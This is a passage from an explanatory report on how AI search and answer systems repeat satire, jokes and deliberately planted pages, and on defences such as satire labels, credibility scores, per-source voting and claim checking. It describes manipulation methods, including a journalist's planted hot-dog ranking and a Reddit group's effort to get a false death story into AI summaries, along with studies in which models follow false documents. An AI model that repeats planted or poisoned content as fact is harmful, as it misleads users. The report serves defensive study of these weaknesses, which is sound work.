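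Golebiewski and boyd therefore want search engines and publishers to anticipate risky voids and fill them in advance. According to Data & Society, the two researchers tried this themselves by holding events where comedians, campaigners and other writers created pages for particular voids. This can't work in general because there are far too many possible odd queries, and nobody would have written about the colour of aircraft at an airshow before the false claim existed.

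Publishing new pages makes most sense for questions that keep coming up. An operator can search its logs for repeated queries with poor results and ask a suitable organisation to publish a page about each. The page should use the words people search for and put the correction in its first sentence. For the sand question, a page headed "Should you add sand to bread dough?" that begins "No, never add sand to food" would probably rank near the joke, and a short extract from it would still contain the answer.

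## Telling satire, jokes and planted pages from reliable sources

A search can return a joke or a planted page alongside good ones, and the model has to select which to use. People often find this easy. On a satirical news site, for example, they see the site's name, a silly photo and other absurd headlines before reading the article, while the model usually receives none of these.

### What the model doesn't see

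Before a page reaches the model, software typically strips out the images, menus and layout, splits the remaining text into passages, and keeps those that best match the query. A satirical article might report that a mayor has banned Tuesdays. The headline is obviously a joke, but a passage from the middle might read "Councillors approved the measure by nine votes to two, and it takes effect in March". Much of satire consists of sentences like this because it imitates real news.

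Republishing satire also hides its original publisher. A software company reposted The Onion's joke advice to eat rocks on its own website, which was not satirical, so a system with a complete list of satirical websites would still have missed the copy.

### Relevance and credibility

To find out what makes a model believe a page, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to collect real pages that supported each answer. From each page they kept only the stretch of text that best matched the question, without its web address, date or headings. A model then read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and gave an answer. The researchers scored each passage by its win rate:

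win rate = times the model gave the passage's answer / times it saw the passage with an opposing one

They then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding the line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised it substantially, although the line contains no evidence.

Ignoring references is partly reasonable, since anyone planting a false page can invent some. But the models' preference for text that matches the question adds to a similar bias in retrievers. The models in the experiment, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now very old. They also could not have judged the sources by name, because the researchers had removed the web addresses.

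Later tests did give models the sources. For *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), the researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They labelled each document with a matching web address and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. These were the error rates for fan fiction:

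| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction is the only source, and the model answers instead of abstaining | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica, and the model fails to give Britannica's answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| The model summarises both and includes a fact found only in the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

The second row shows that o3 could tell an encyclopaedia from fan fiction, but almost always answered from the fan fiction when it had no better source. The search for the SCP toaster was similar, because few pages about the toaster contradict the story.

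Models also sometimes used sources they had labelled unreliable. Gemini's written reasoning for one summary described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but the summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much the name of a source influences 13 open models. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation, then asked a multiple-choice question about it. They calculated the preference for the source of answer A as:

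preference = p(A | tables with sources named) − p(A | tables without sources)

Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. But when the researchers included the social media table twice, every model favoured it over the government's. The copy shifted preferences by an average of 34 percentage points when it came from a second user and 30 points when it came from the same user. A single table shared by two users shifted them by only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, so a joke copied onto several websites could outweigh one official page.

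A single false page can also be enough to mislead an AI model. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles and placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first set of search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, although the group was small.

Several other articles in the artificial web supported the truth, but a model had to read them to benefit. GPT-5 made about 6.6 searches and page reads per question when the false article was present, hardly more than the 6.5 it made when the article was absent. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top result as the most reliable, but they did not test the false article in a lower position. They also gave the models only basic instructions, so a commercial search product might do better.

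### Recognising satire

The best recent models understand satire well when they have the whole article and know that it is satire. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to explain articles from The Onion and the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 4.9 out of 5 for their explanations, as judged by another model. Four small open models did much worse and often restated the articles' invented people and events as fact. Since the task was to explain the satire, the scores don't show whether the models would have noticed it unprompted.

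Noticing satire in a single sentence is much harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a sentence came from Romanian satirical or ordinary news once the names were removed. Random guessing scores about 50% on the measure used, macro-F1. GPT-5 mini scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Luna 68.1%. On a harder set of 391 sentences that mixed Romanian with another language, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%.

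The two studies differ in language and task as well as text length, and removing names also removes clues. Still, one would expect a large gap if satire depends on context. A search snippet is usually longer than a sentence but shorter than a full article.

Sarcasm poses a similar problem. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) reports that rewriting sarcastic passages in a neutral tone improved models' results by 4.3% when the passages were factually correct, but by 0.5% or less when false ones were mixed in. A neutral version of the Reddit comment about pizza would be a plain instruction to add glue, without the tone that might have shown it was a joke. The system in *Reading with Intent* (2025) also tags passages with their intent, which could preserve that clue.

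### The hot-dog champion

The BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026) described a test by the journalist Thomas Germain. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with himself first. The page cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking.

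Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not fooled, according to Germain, and the other chatbots sometimes suspected a joke. He then added a statement that the page was not satire. A system can't rely on authors to label their pages honestly.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's figures show practically no searches for the topic, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. A personal website is also normally a good source on its owner, so the systems had some reason to treat this one as reliable.

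The test shows that a single page on a personal website can be enough, but not how often such pages succeed, whether Germain's standing as a journalist helped, or whether Claude resists planted pages in general. Answering those questions would take many pages and repeated queries, as in the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

### The president and the rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary feature, Search Assist, stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article from WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump.

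Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* linked the false answer to r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum with about 45,000 subscribers. Its members had been posting absurd claims since January, hoping AI systems would repeat them. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and promised updates.

The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the answer partly to poisoned training data. Retrieval is a more likely cause because the answer linked to the false article, though only DuckDuckGo could confirm this by running the model without search.

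A well-covered subject can still have a data void around one strange claim. Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, but reliable websites had no reason to deny that he had died of rabies. The lack of coverage was strong evidence that the claim was false, because every major news site would report a president's death. A system could use this kind of evidence by estimating how widely the press would cover an event if it were real, then searching for that coverage.

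The case shows that an organised group of jokers can get a falsehood about a famous person into an AI summary, but not how easily. The forum's members had also made other false claims, such as that blue whales are orange, and a fair estimate would have to count all the claims that never reached a summary.

### Labelling satire and limiting forums

A search company can label satire when it indexes a page, before anyone types a query. It starts with a list of known satirical and fiction sites, then looks for notices such as the SCP Foundation's. It can run a capable model on the full text of each remaining page to check whether the page is a joke. This takes a lot of computation, but is needed only once for each version of a page. Next, the company compares the text with other pages to find copies, so that a repost gets the same label as the original. Finally, it attaches the label to every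 passage, because a label stored only with the page could be lost when the page is split.

Smaller classifiers need less computing power but make too many mistakes to use alone. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained several to separate satire from fake news, and the best was right 87.58% of the time. A search engine has a different task, because it needs to separate satire from all other content, most of which is serious.

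Suppose 10 of every 1,000 pages are satirical, and a classifier catches 88% of them but also flags 12% of serious pages. It would flag about 9 satirical pages and 119 serious ones, so roughly 93% of its flags would be wrong. The classifier is useful for choosing which pages a better model should check, but the system should not remove pages based on its flags alone.

In 2024, Google introduced some limits on user-generated content that could offer misleading advice. Such limits can help in cases like the glue comment, but they would probably have missed the hot-dog page if they covered only forums and social media. Labels for satire would not have stopped that page either, because it looked like an ordinary ranking.

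These limits also remove good answers. If a discontinued printer shows an undocumented error code, the only person who has explained it may be a forum user who fixed the same model. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise a Britannica article and a Reddit post, it included a fact found only on Reddit 57% of the time. They counted this as an error, but the printer's owner would need the summary to include a fact found only on a forum.

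Like confidence thresholds, the limits should therefore depend on how much harm a false answer could do. A bad tip about printer settings wastes a few minutes, so a forum post is enough evidence, preferably one with a reply from someone who tried the tip. For advice about eating something or mixing cleaning products, the system should require a better source.

### Passing credibility scores to the model

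Instead of removing weak sources, the system can tell the model how far to trust each one. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this credibility-aware generation. They rate each document's relevance, R, and the reliability of its source, S, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They also measure its age at the time of the question, T, and lower the relevance rating of old documents:

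credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/threshold⌋, 1), S)

The brackets around T/threshold mean rounding down to a whole number. A satirical article published today that matches the query perfectly has R = 3, T = 0 and S = 1, so its credibility is min(3, 1) = 1. Because the formula takes the lower rating, a close match to the query cannot make up for an unreliable source.

An official page with R = 3 and S = 3 also gets 1 if its age is two and a half times the threshold. The age penalty makes sense for a question about who holds a job, but not for one about the boiling point of mercury, so an operator should apply it only to facts that change.

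Simply adding the ratings to the model's input had mixed results. Pan and colleagues tested this on 480 news questions, using a mix of real and fake articles. ChatGPT's score rose from 0.231 to 0.408 out of 1 and Mistral-7B's rose from 0.204 to 0.315, but LLaMA-2-70B's fell from 0.430 to 0.279.

They then trained models to use the ratings. They took about 15,000 existing examples, labelled the documents, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the known correct answer. After training on these explanations, the Mistral model scored 0.613. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to use the ratings.

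Even 0.613 is optimistic for a real search engine, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and rated them accordingly, while a search engine has to rate sites it knows nothing about. Giving every new site a low score may suppress the only good page on an obscure subject, but giving them all a middling score helps planted pages. Ratings for whole sites also hide differences between topics, since a hobbyist's site may be excellent on steam engines and unreliable on medicine.

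Favouring institutions has its own risks. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

Training can also make a model less sensitive to repetition. Schuster and colleagues gave a small model pairs of inputs that were identical except that one repeated a table, and trained it to minimise:

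loss = 0.2 × D(p₀ ‖ p₁) + 0.8 × D(p₀ ‖ p₂)

Here p₀ is the original model's answer probabilities without the repetition. The trained model's probabilities are p₁ without the repetition and p₂ with it, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when text is repeated.

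Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating a social media table from 33.2 percentage points to 7.2. An instruction alone usually did not restore the original preferences. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would also have worked in their test. The training might be more useful on the web, where copies often have different wording and are harder to find, but the researchers did not test this.

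### Answering from each source separately

When a model reads all its sources together, one of them can dominate the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, which prevents this by splitting the retrieved passages into small groups and having the model answer the query from each group separately. In one version, RobustRAG then extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model writes a new answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

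Suppose someone asks what to rub on a wooden drawer that sticks, and the search returns five pages. With one page in each group, the answers might be:

| Source | Answer from that source alone |
|---|---|
| Furniture maker's guide | Candle wax |
| DIY magazine | Candle wax or dry soap |
| Woodworking blog | Candle wax |
| Forum joke | Maple syrup |
| Shop selling metal drawer runners | No answer |

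"Candle wax" appears in three answers, "dry soap" in one and "maple syrup" in one. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, the model recommends candle wax. The joke counts only once, no matter how high it ranks or how closely its wording matches the query.

Suppose the magazine and the blog had both copied the joke. Maple syrup would have three votes and candle wax one, so the system would recommend syrup. If it recognised the copies and counted them as one source, each answer would have one vote. Neither would reach the minimum of two, so the system would withhold the summary. It could instead use credibility scores to favour the furniture maker, if it had good reason to trust that site.

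Xiang and colleagues mainly tested cases with one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passages contained. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

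These results depend on helpful passages outnumbering malicious ones, which they often don't for an unusual query. The method also discards true details that only one source mentions, such as the dry soap. It needs six model calls instead of one for the drawer question. It can also fail when the answer requires facts from different pages, for example when one page names a singer's home town and another gives the town's population. Larger groups are more likely to keep those two pages together, but a bad page can then spoil the answer from its whole group.

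An operator could limit the extra computation by using the method only for suspicious queries. If DuckDuckGo's system had read its two cited sources separately, the false article would have supported the claim that Trump had died, and the ABC report would have given no answer. A rule requiring at least two supporting sources would then have blocked the claim, unless the search had also returned other pages that repeated the joke.

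## Writing an answer from weak or conflicting evidence

After the system selects passages, the model writes an answer from them and from what it learned in training. A basic system doesn't require the model to check whether the passages answer the question before it starts writing.

Suppose someone asks how many steps there are in the lighthouse at Skell Point, an invented place. The model learned from an old guidebook that there are 112. The right reply depends on what the search returned:

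| Situation | Passages | Best reply | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text suffices and is right | The lighthouse's own website gives 112 | 112 | Misreading the page, which is fairly rare |
| The text is relevant but insufficient | A tourist page gives only the tower's height, 31 metres | The pages do not give the number | Dividing 31 metres by the height of a typical step and answering 155 |
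| The text conflicts with parametric knowledge | One page gives 96 | 96 if builders have replaced the staircase, 112 if the page is a joke | Following or ignoring the page without weighing it |
| The passages conflict with one another | An old page gives 112, a newer one 96 and a blog 104 | The current number, with the reason for the difference | Picking one number and not mentioning the others |

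### Whether the passages contain an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out largely at Google, defines retrieved text as sufficient for a query if it supports a plausible, definite answer. The answer does not have to be true, because a live search system has no list of true answers to check against. An April Fool's story about the lighthouse would therefore count as sufficient if it gave a figure for the number of steps.

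Text about the right subject may not contain enough information to answer a query. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, that is enough to answer France. Contradictory text is insufficient unless it shows which version applies.

The researchers had people label 115 pairs of queries and texts. In many pairs, the text mentioned the query's subject without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched these labels 93% of the time, and a smaller model, FLAMe, matched 87.8%. Neither model needed the right answer as input, so a search engine could use either on live queries.

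Joren and colleagues then had several models answer the same 115 queries:

| Model | Sufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

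Better retrieval would help all four models, but Gemini still gave a wrong answer to one query in seven when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer. Some of these errors occur because a model finds the necessary facts but combines them incorrectly.

On larger sets of questions, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of those for which the text didn't contain enough information. Some of those questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training.

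### Why insufficient text can encourage a wrong answer

Models abstained less often when they had retrieved text. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieved text and on 18.6% with it. Joren and colleagues suspect that any text on the subject makes a model more confident. However, 77.4% of the FreshQA questions came with enough text to answer them, so most of the drop in abstentions was an improvement.

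Questions with no answer are a better test, because a model should abstain on them whatever the search returns. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, adding search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average.

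The type of page mattered far more than the presence of search results. The models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every relevant page seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every relevant page indicated that there was no answer. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the search returned, because people seldom write pages about questions with no known answer.

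Pages that nearly answer a question may do more harm than irrelevant ones. *IRB* (2026) examined false-premise questions that models handled correctly without documents. The models were more likely to attempt an answer when given retrieved text on the subject, but could still use their own knowledge when the text was obviously unhelpful. In the lighthouse example, a page giving the tower's height is more dangerous than a page about bicycles, because a model can turn the height into a plausible number of steps.

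### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The simplest way to use a sufficiency label is to withhold every answer based on text labelled insufficient. In the 115-query test, this rule would have suited Gemini 1.5 Pro but not GPT-4o. It would have removed 21 wrong answers and five right ones from Gemini, compared with eight wrong answers and 12 right ones from GPT-4o.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's own confidence. They asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. A logistic regression then estimated the chance of a wrong answer:

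log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0. The researchers fitted a, b and c to answers they had already marked. The system withholds an answer when the estimated risk is above the operator's threshold.

Adding the sufficiency label generally made the shown answers 2% to 10% more accurate than using confidence alone, when both methods answered the same share of questions. The gain was over 5% when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often require facts from several pages. The label did not improve Gemma's accuracy on a harder set, where it was right only 18.4% of the time.

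This method is designed to catch missing evidence rather than false evidence. An April Fools' page that gives 96 steps counts as sufficient evidence and probably also raises the model's confidence, so both signals make the system more likely to present the joke as an answer.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. The researchers asked each question without a document, then with a document in which they had sometimes changed the answer. When GPT-4o had been right on its own and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus.

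The models were more likely to reject absurd changes to a document than subtle ones. When asked without a document for the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, although the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. It was also more likely to keep its original answer when its confidence in that answer was high. Neither tendency is reliable, since GPT-4o also accepted a document that gave a speed-skating record as ten times the real one.

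More recent models can follow a false document even more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, with little difference between famous and obscure subjects. GPT-5.5 could answer 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the result. However, a model might reasonably think the user wants it to assume that a sentence in their own message is true, and it has less reason to think so about a web page.

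Models were less likely to adopt the false sentence when they had already given an answer. When GPT-5.5 answered first and then read the false sentence, it switched 94.6% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.0% on famous ones. A search system could therefore have the model draft an answer before it reads the pages, though the benefit would be smallest for rare subjects, where false pages are most common.

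The instructions made the largest difference. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When the models were warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that telling GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge gave much less protection against plausible passages that contradicted its answer than against implausible ones. With this instruction, the model kept its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage disagreed but was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage disagreed and was plausible. In one example, the plausible passage attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and the implausible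 one attributes them to a dance party.

GPT-5.2 was not always wrong to change its answer, because the plausible passages came from real sources on questions with more than one acceptable answer. But the pattern suggests that deadpan satire is more dangerous than obvious nonsense. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) also found that fluent writing makes models more likely to repeat a false statement. Expanding a bare statement into a coherent passage raised the likelihood in all 31 open models they tested, by a median of 19 percentage points.

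Small changes in wording can matter even more. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course", the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave its memorised answer changed by 95 percentage points. An operator should therefore test a model with the exact instructions and page format that the search product uses.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that whether a fact was changing or disputed predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is a problem because a current page is most useful when a fact has changed since the model was trained.

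### When the passages disagree with one another

Two pages can disagree without either being wrong. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *DRAGged into Conflicts*) collected Google results for 458 queries and had experts classify the differences between the pages. If pages describe different aspects of a subject, the answer should combine them. If they express conflicting opinions or research findings, the answer should describe the disagreement neutrally. It should rely on newer pages when older ones are out of date, and leave out pages that are wrong.

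In the lighthouse example, 112 may be out of date, and the blogger who counted 104 may have included the steps outside the door. A model can't determine this from the three numbers alone. Cattan and colleagues had this problem with the query "When did Toyota first come?", for which Google's snippets gave several dates, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, so the researchers replaced the snippets with longer extracts. A search engine could do the same whenever its snippets disagree.

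With a standard prompt, models handled differences between pages appropriately in 59% to 68% of cases. This rose by 9 percentage points on average when the model named the type of conflict before answering, and by 24 when it was told the correct type. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore recognising why the pages differ, which the best model did correctly in only 65.3% of cases.

The extra step helped most with conflicting opinions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in reasoning mode rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. When the pages did not conflict, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. The study provides little evidence about jokes and planted pages, because only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation.

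*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), like RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately, but it replaces the vote with a debate in which copies of the model compare their evidence and revise their answers. The debate is meant to remove false answers but keep several correct ones when a name is ambiguous, as with two people called Michael Jordan.

### Instructions and training

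An instruction to answer only from the retrieved text discourages the model from adding unsupported facts, but a model that follows it will also repeat false claims in that text. A better instruction would also ask the model to say when the pages do not answer the question, report disagreements between them, and avoid presenting a claim as fact if it contradicts something well established.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, telling six models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. If both kinds of error matter equally, the instruction is worth using when more than about 13% of queries have no answer. Adding examples of good abstention raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with slightly lower accuracy.

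Training a model to abstain has proved harder than one might expect. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In one version, they chose 400 questions with insufficient text and changed the answers to "I don't know". On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, these were the results:

| Mistral model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
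|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on the original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Trained with 400 "I don't know" answers | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The training made the model abstain less often. One possible reason is that many other examples with insufficient text still had a definite answer. About 55% of the Musique test questions had insufficient text, and if the training questions were similar, about 700 of them trained the model to answer anyway. The researchers also found the training unstable, so the result is stronger evidence against this training method than against training in general.

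Matched examples might teach the distinction better. A developer could give the model the lighthouse question twice, once with a page that states the number and once with that sentence removed from the page, and reward an answer only in the first case. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses similar matched documents to test whether a model's answer changes when the crucial evidence does. It also describes Context-DPO, a method that trains models to prefer answers faithful to the supplied text. This training should reduce invented details but would not help when the page itself is false.

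*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) tries to separate the two problems. It trains a grading model to judge first whether the documents support another model's answer, and then whether the answer is true according to the grading model's own knowledge. This could catch advice to eat rocks, which contradicts a great deal of training text. It would help much less with the number of steps in an obscure lighthouse, which the grading model is unlikely to know.

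### Context-aware decoding

An operator with access to the model's probabilities can also change how it chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which favours words that the retrieved text has made more likely. The new probability of a word y is proportional to:

p(y | query, text) × [p(y | query, text) / p(y | query)]^α

Both probabilities also take into account the words written so far. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, the same rule is:

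adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with text − α × logit without text

Suppose the lighthouse model is choosing between "96" and "112", and that each number is a single token (the unit of text a model predicts). Without the page, it gives 96 a probability of 0.1 and 112 a probability of 0.9. A page that gives 96 changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 1, the calculation is:

96: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.1) = 3.60

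112: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.9) = 0.18

Dividing each by their total gives 96 a probability of about 95%, up from 60%. This adjustment helps if the page announces a new staircase, but if the page is an April Fool's story about thieves who stole 16 steps, it makes a false answer look almost certain. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it includes no term for whether the page is true.

The main test of the method has the same limitation. In NQ-Swap, researchers replace the correct answer in a document with a random name and count the model as right if it repeats that name. With the method, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, which shows that it followed the documents more closely. Its score on questions with unaltered documents also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the method helped when the document was right.

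Those models often ignored their documents. There is little reason to apply the adjustment to a model that already follows a single false sentence 98% of the time. In principle, an operator could weaken the influence of pages with poor credibility scores by lowering α, even below zero, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### When following the page helps

Figures from *ClashEval* show how the value of obedience depends on the pages. Take only the cases where either the page or the model's parametric knowledge is right, but not both. GPT-4o used the page 90.3% of the time when the page was right and kept its own answer 32.7% of the time when the page was wrong. For Claude Opus, the figures were 90.1% and 58.5%. Their accuracy would vary with the share of right pages as follows:

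| Share of conflicts in which the page is right | Model that always follows the page | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 65% |

Always following the page works best when almost every page is reliable, as might be the case with a company's own manuals, but it works badly in a data void full of jokes. Claude Opus was better than GPT-4o at telling which pages were wrong, so it did better in the data void without rejecting correct pages more often.

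Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question once with the page and once without, then kept the answer whose probability ranked higher among answers of the same type (with or without a page). They compared ranks because answers based on a page nearly always had high probabilities. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which GPT-4o copied a wrong page although it had answered correctly without it fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it rejected a correct page rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method needs two answers per query and offers little protection when the model has learned nothing about the subject.

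### Reasoning models and repeated searches in 2026

Reasoning models and agents that search repeatedly do better on rare questions when a good page exists, but there is much less evidence that they recognise when no such page exists. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly as its search limit rose from zero to about seven. Its accuracy then levelled off, but it correctly declined to answer less often as the limit rose further.

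AbstentionBench had linked longer reasoning to worse abstention, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b began one answer by expressing uncertainty, then kept returning to the same wrong answer and added invented details that seemed to confirm it.

Studies of how AI models handle poor search results have produced mixed findings. *IRB* found that reasoning models resisted misleading documents better than other models did. But *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions with conflicting or unhelpful search results, found that even leading agents were vulnerable to such results and that more computation often did not reliably improve performance.

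An agent can also find the right page and misread it. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a model trained as a search agent retrieved a document that named a man's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, but then reasoned that it had no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. *Beyond Correctness* proposes rewarding a model during training for reasoning that matches what it retrieved, as well as for a correct final answer.

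These studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less than its predecessors when it has no documents, so it may also abstain more often when its documents are poor. An operator could test this by asking it the lighthouse question three times, once with the tower's height, once with the April Fool's story and once with the notice about the new staircase. The model should answer "96" confidently only when it has the notice.

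## Checking a draft answer before it is shown

The system can check a draft answer before the user sees it. Software (usually a second language model) splits the draft into claims. It then looks for the passage most likely to support each claim, and a checker judges whether the passage does. The system keeps the claims that pass. It deletes or rewrites the others, or withholds the whole summary if too little is left.

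### One answer with three claims

If someone asks how to look after a sourdough starter during a holiday, the model might draft three sentences: a starter keeps for about two weeks in the fridge, feeding it rye flour first makes it last longer, and anyone leaving one for more than five days must register it with the local council.

| Claim | Linked pages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps for two weeks in the fridge | A baking site that gives two weeks, and a flour shop's price list | Supported, so the system keeps it |
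| Rye flour makes it last longer | The same price list | Unsupported, so the system deletes it |
| Owners must register it with the council | A humour site's mock news story about the new rule | Supported, so the system keeps it |

The checker removes the rye claim, which may well be true. It keeps the false council claim, as it is designed to, because the humour site does contain that claim. If the rye claim was true, the check raised the share of false claims from one in three to one in two.

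Two measures describe how well an answer's links back it up:

citation recall = statements that their links fully support / all statements

citation precision = links that support their statement / all links

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early audit in which people judged the citations of four AI search engines this way. The sourdough draft has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/4, because the price list supports neither of the claims it is cited for. After the system deletes the rye claim and the price list, both scores are 100%, and the answer still sends people to the council.

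LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers of this kind. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a small checker, is instructed to judge a claim "only using the facts in the document". This prevents it from passing a claim merely because it sounds right, but also from rejecting one on the grounds that councils do not register sourdough. The checker therefore still needs the labels for satire and source credibility along with the passage.

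### Where splitting and matching go wrong

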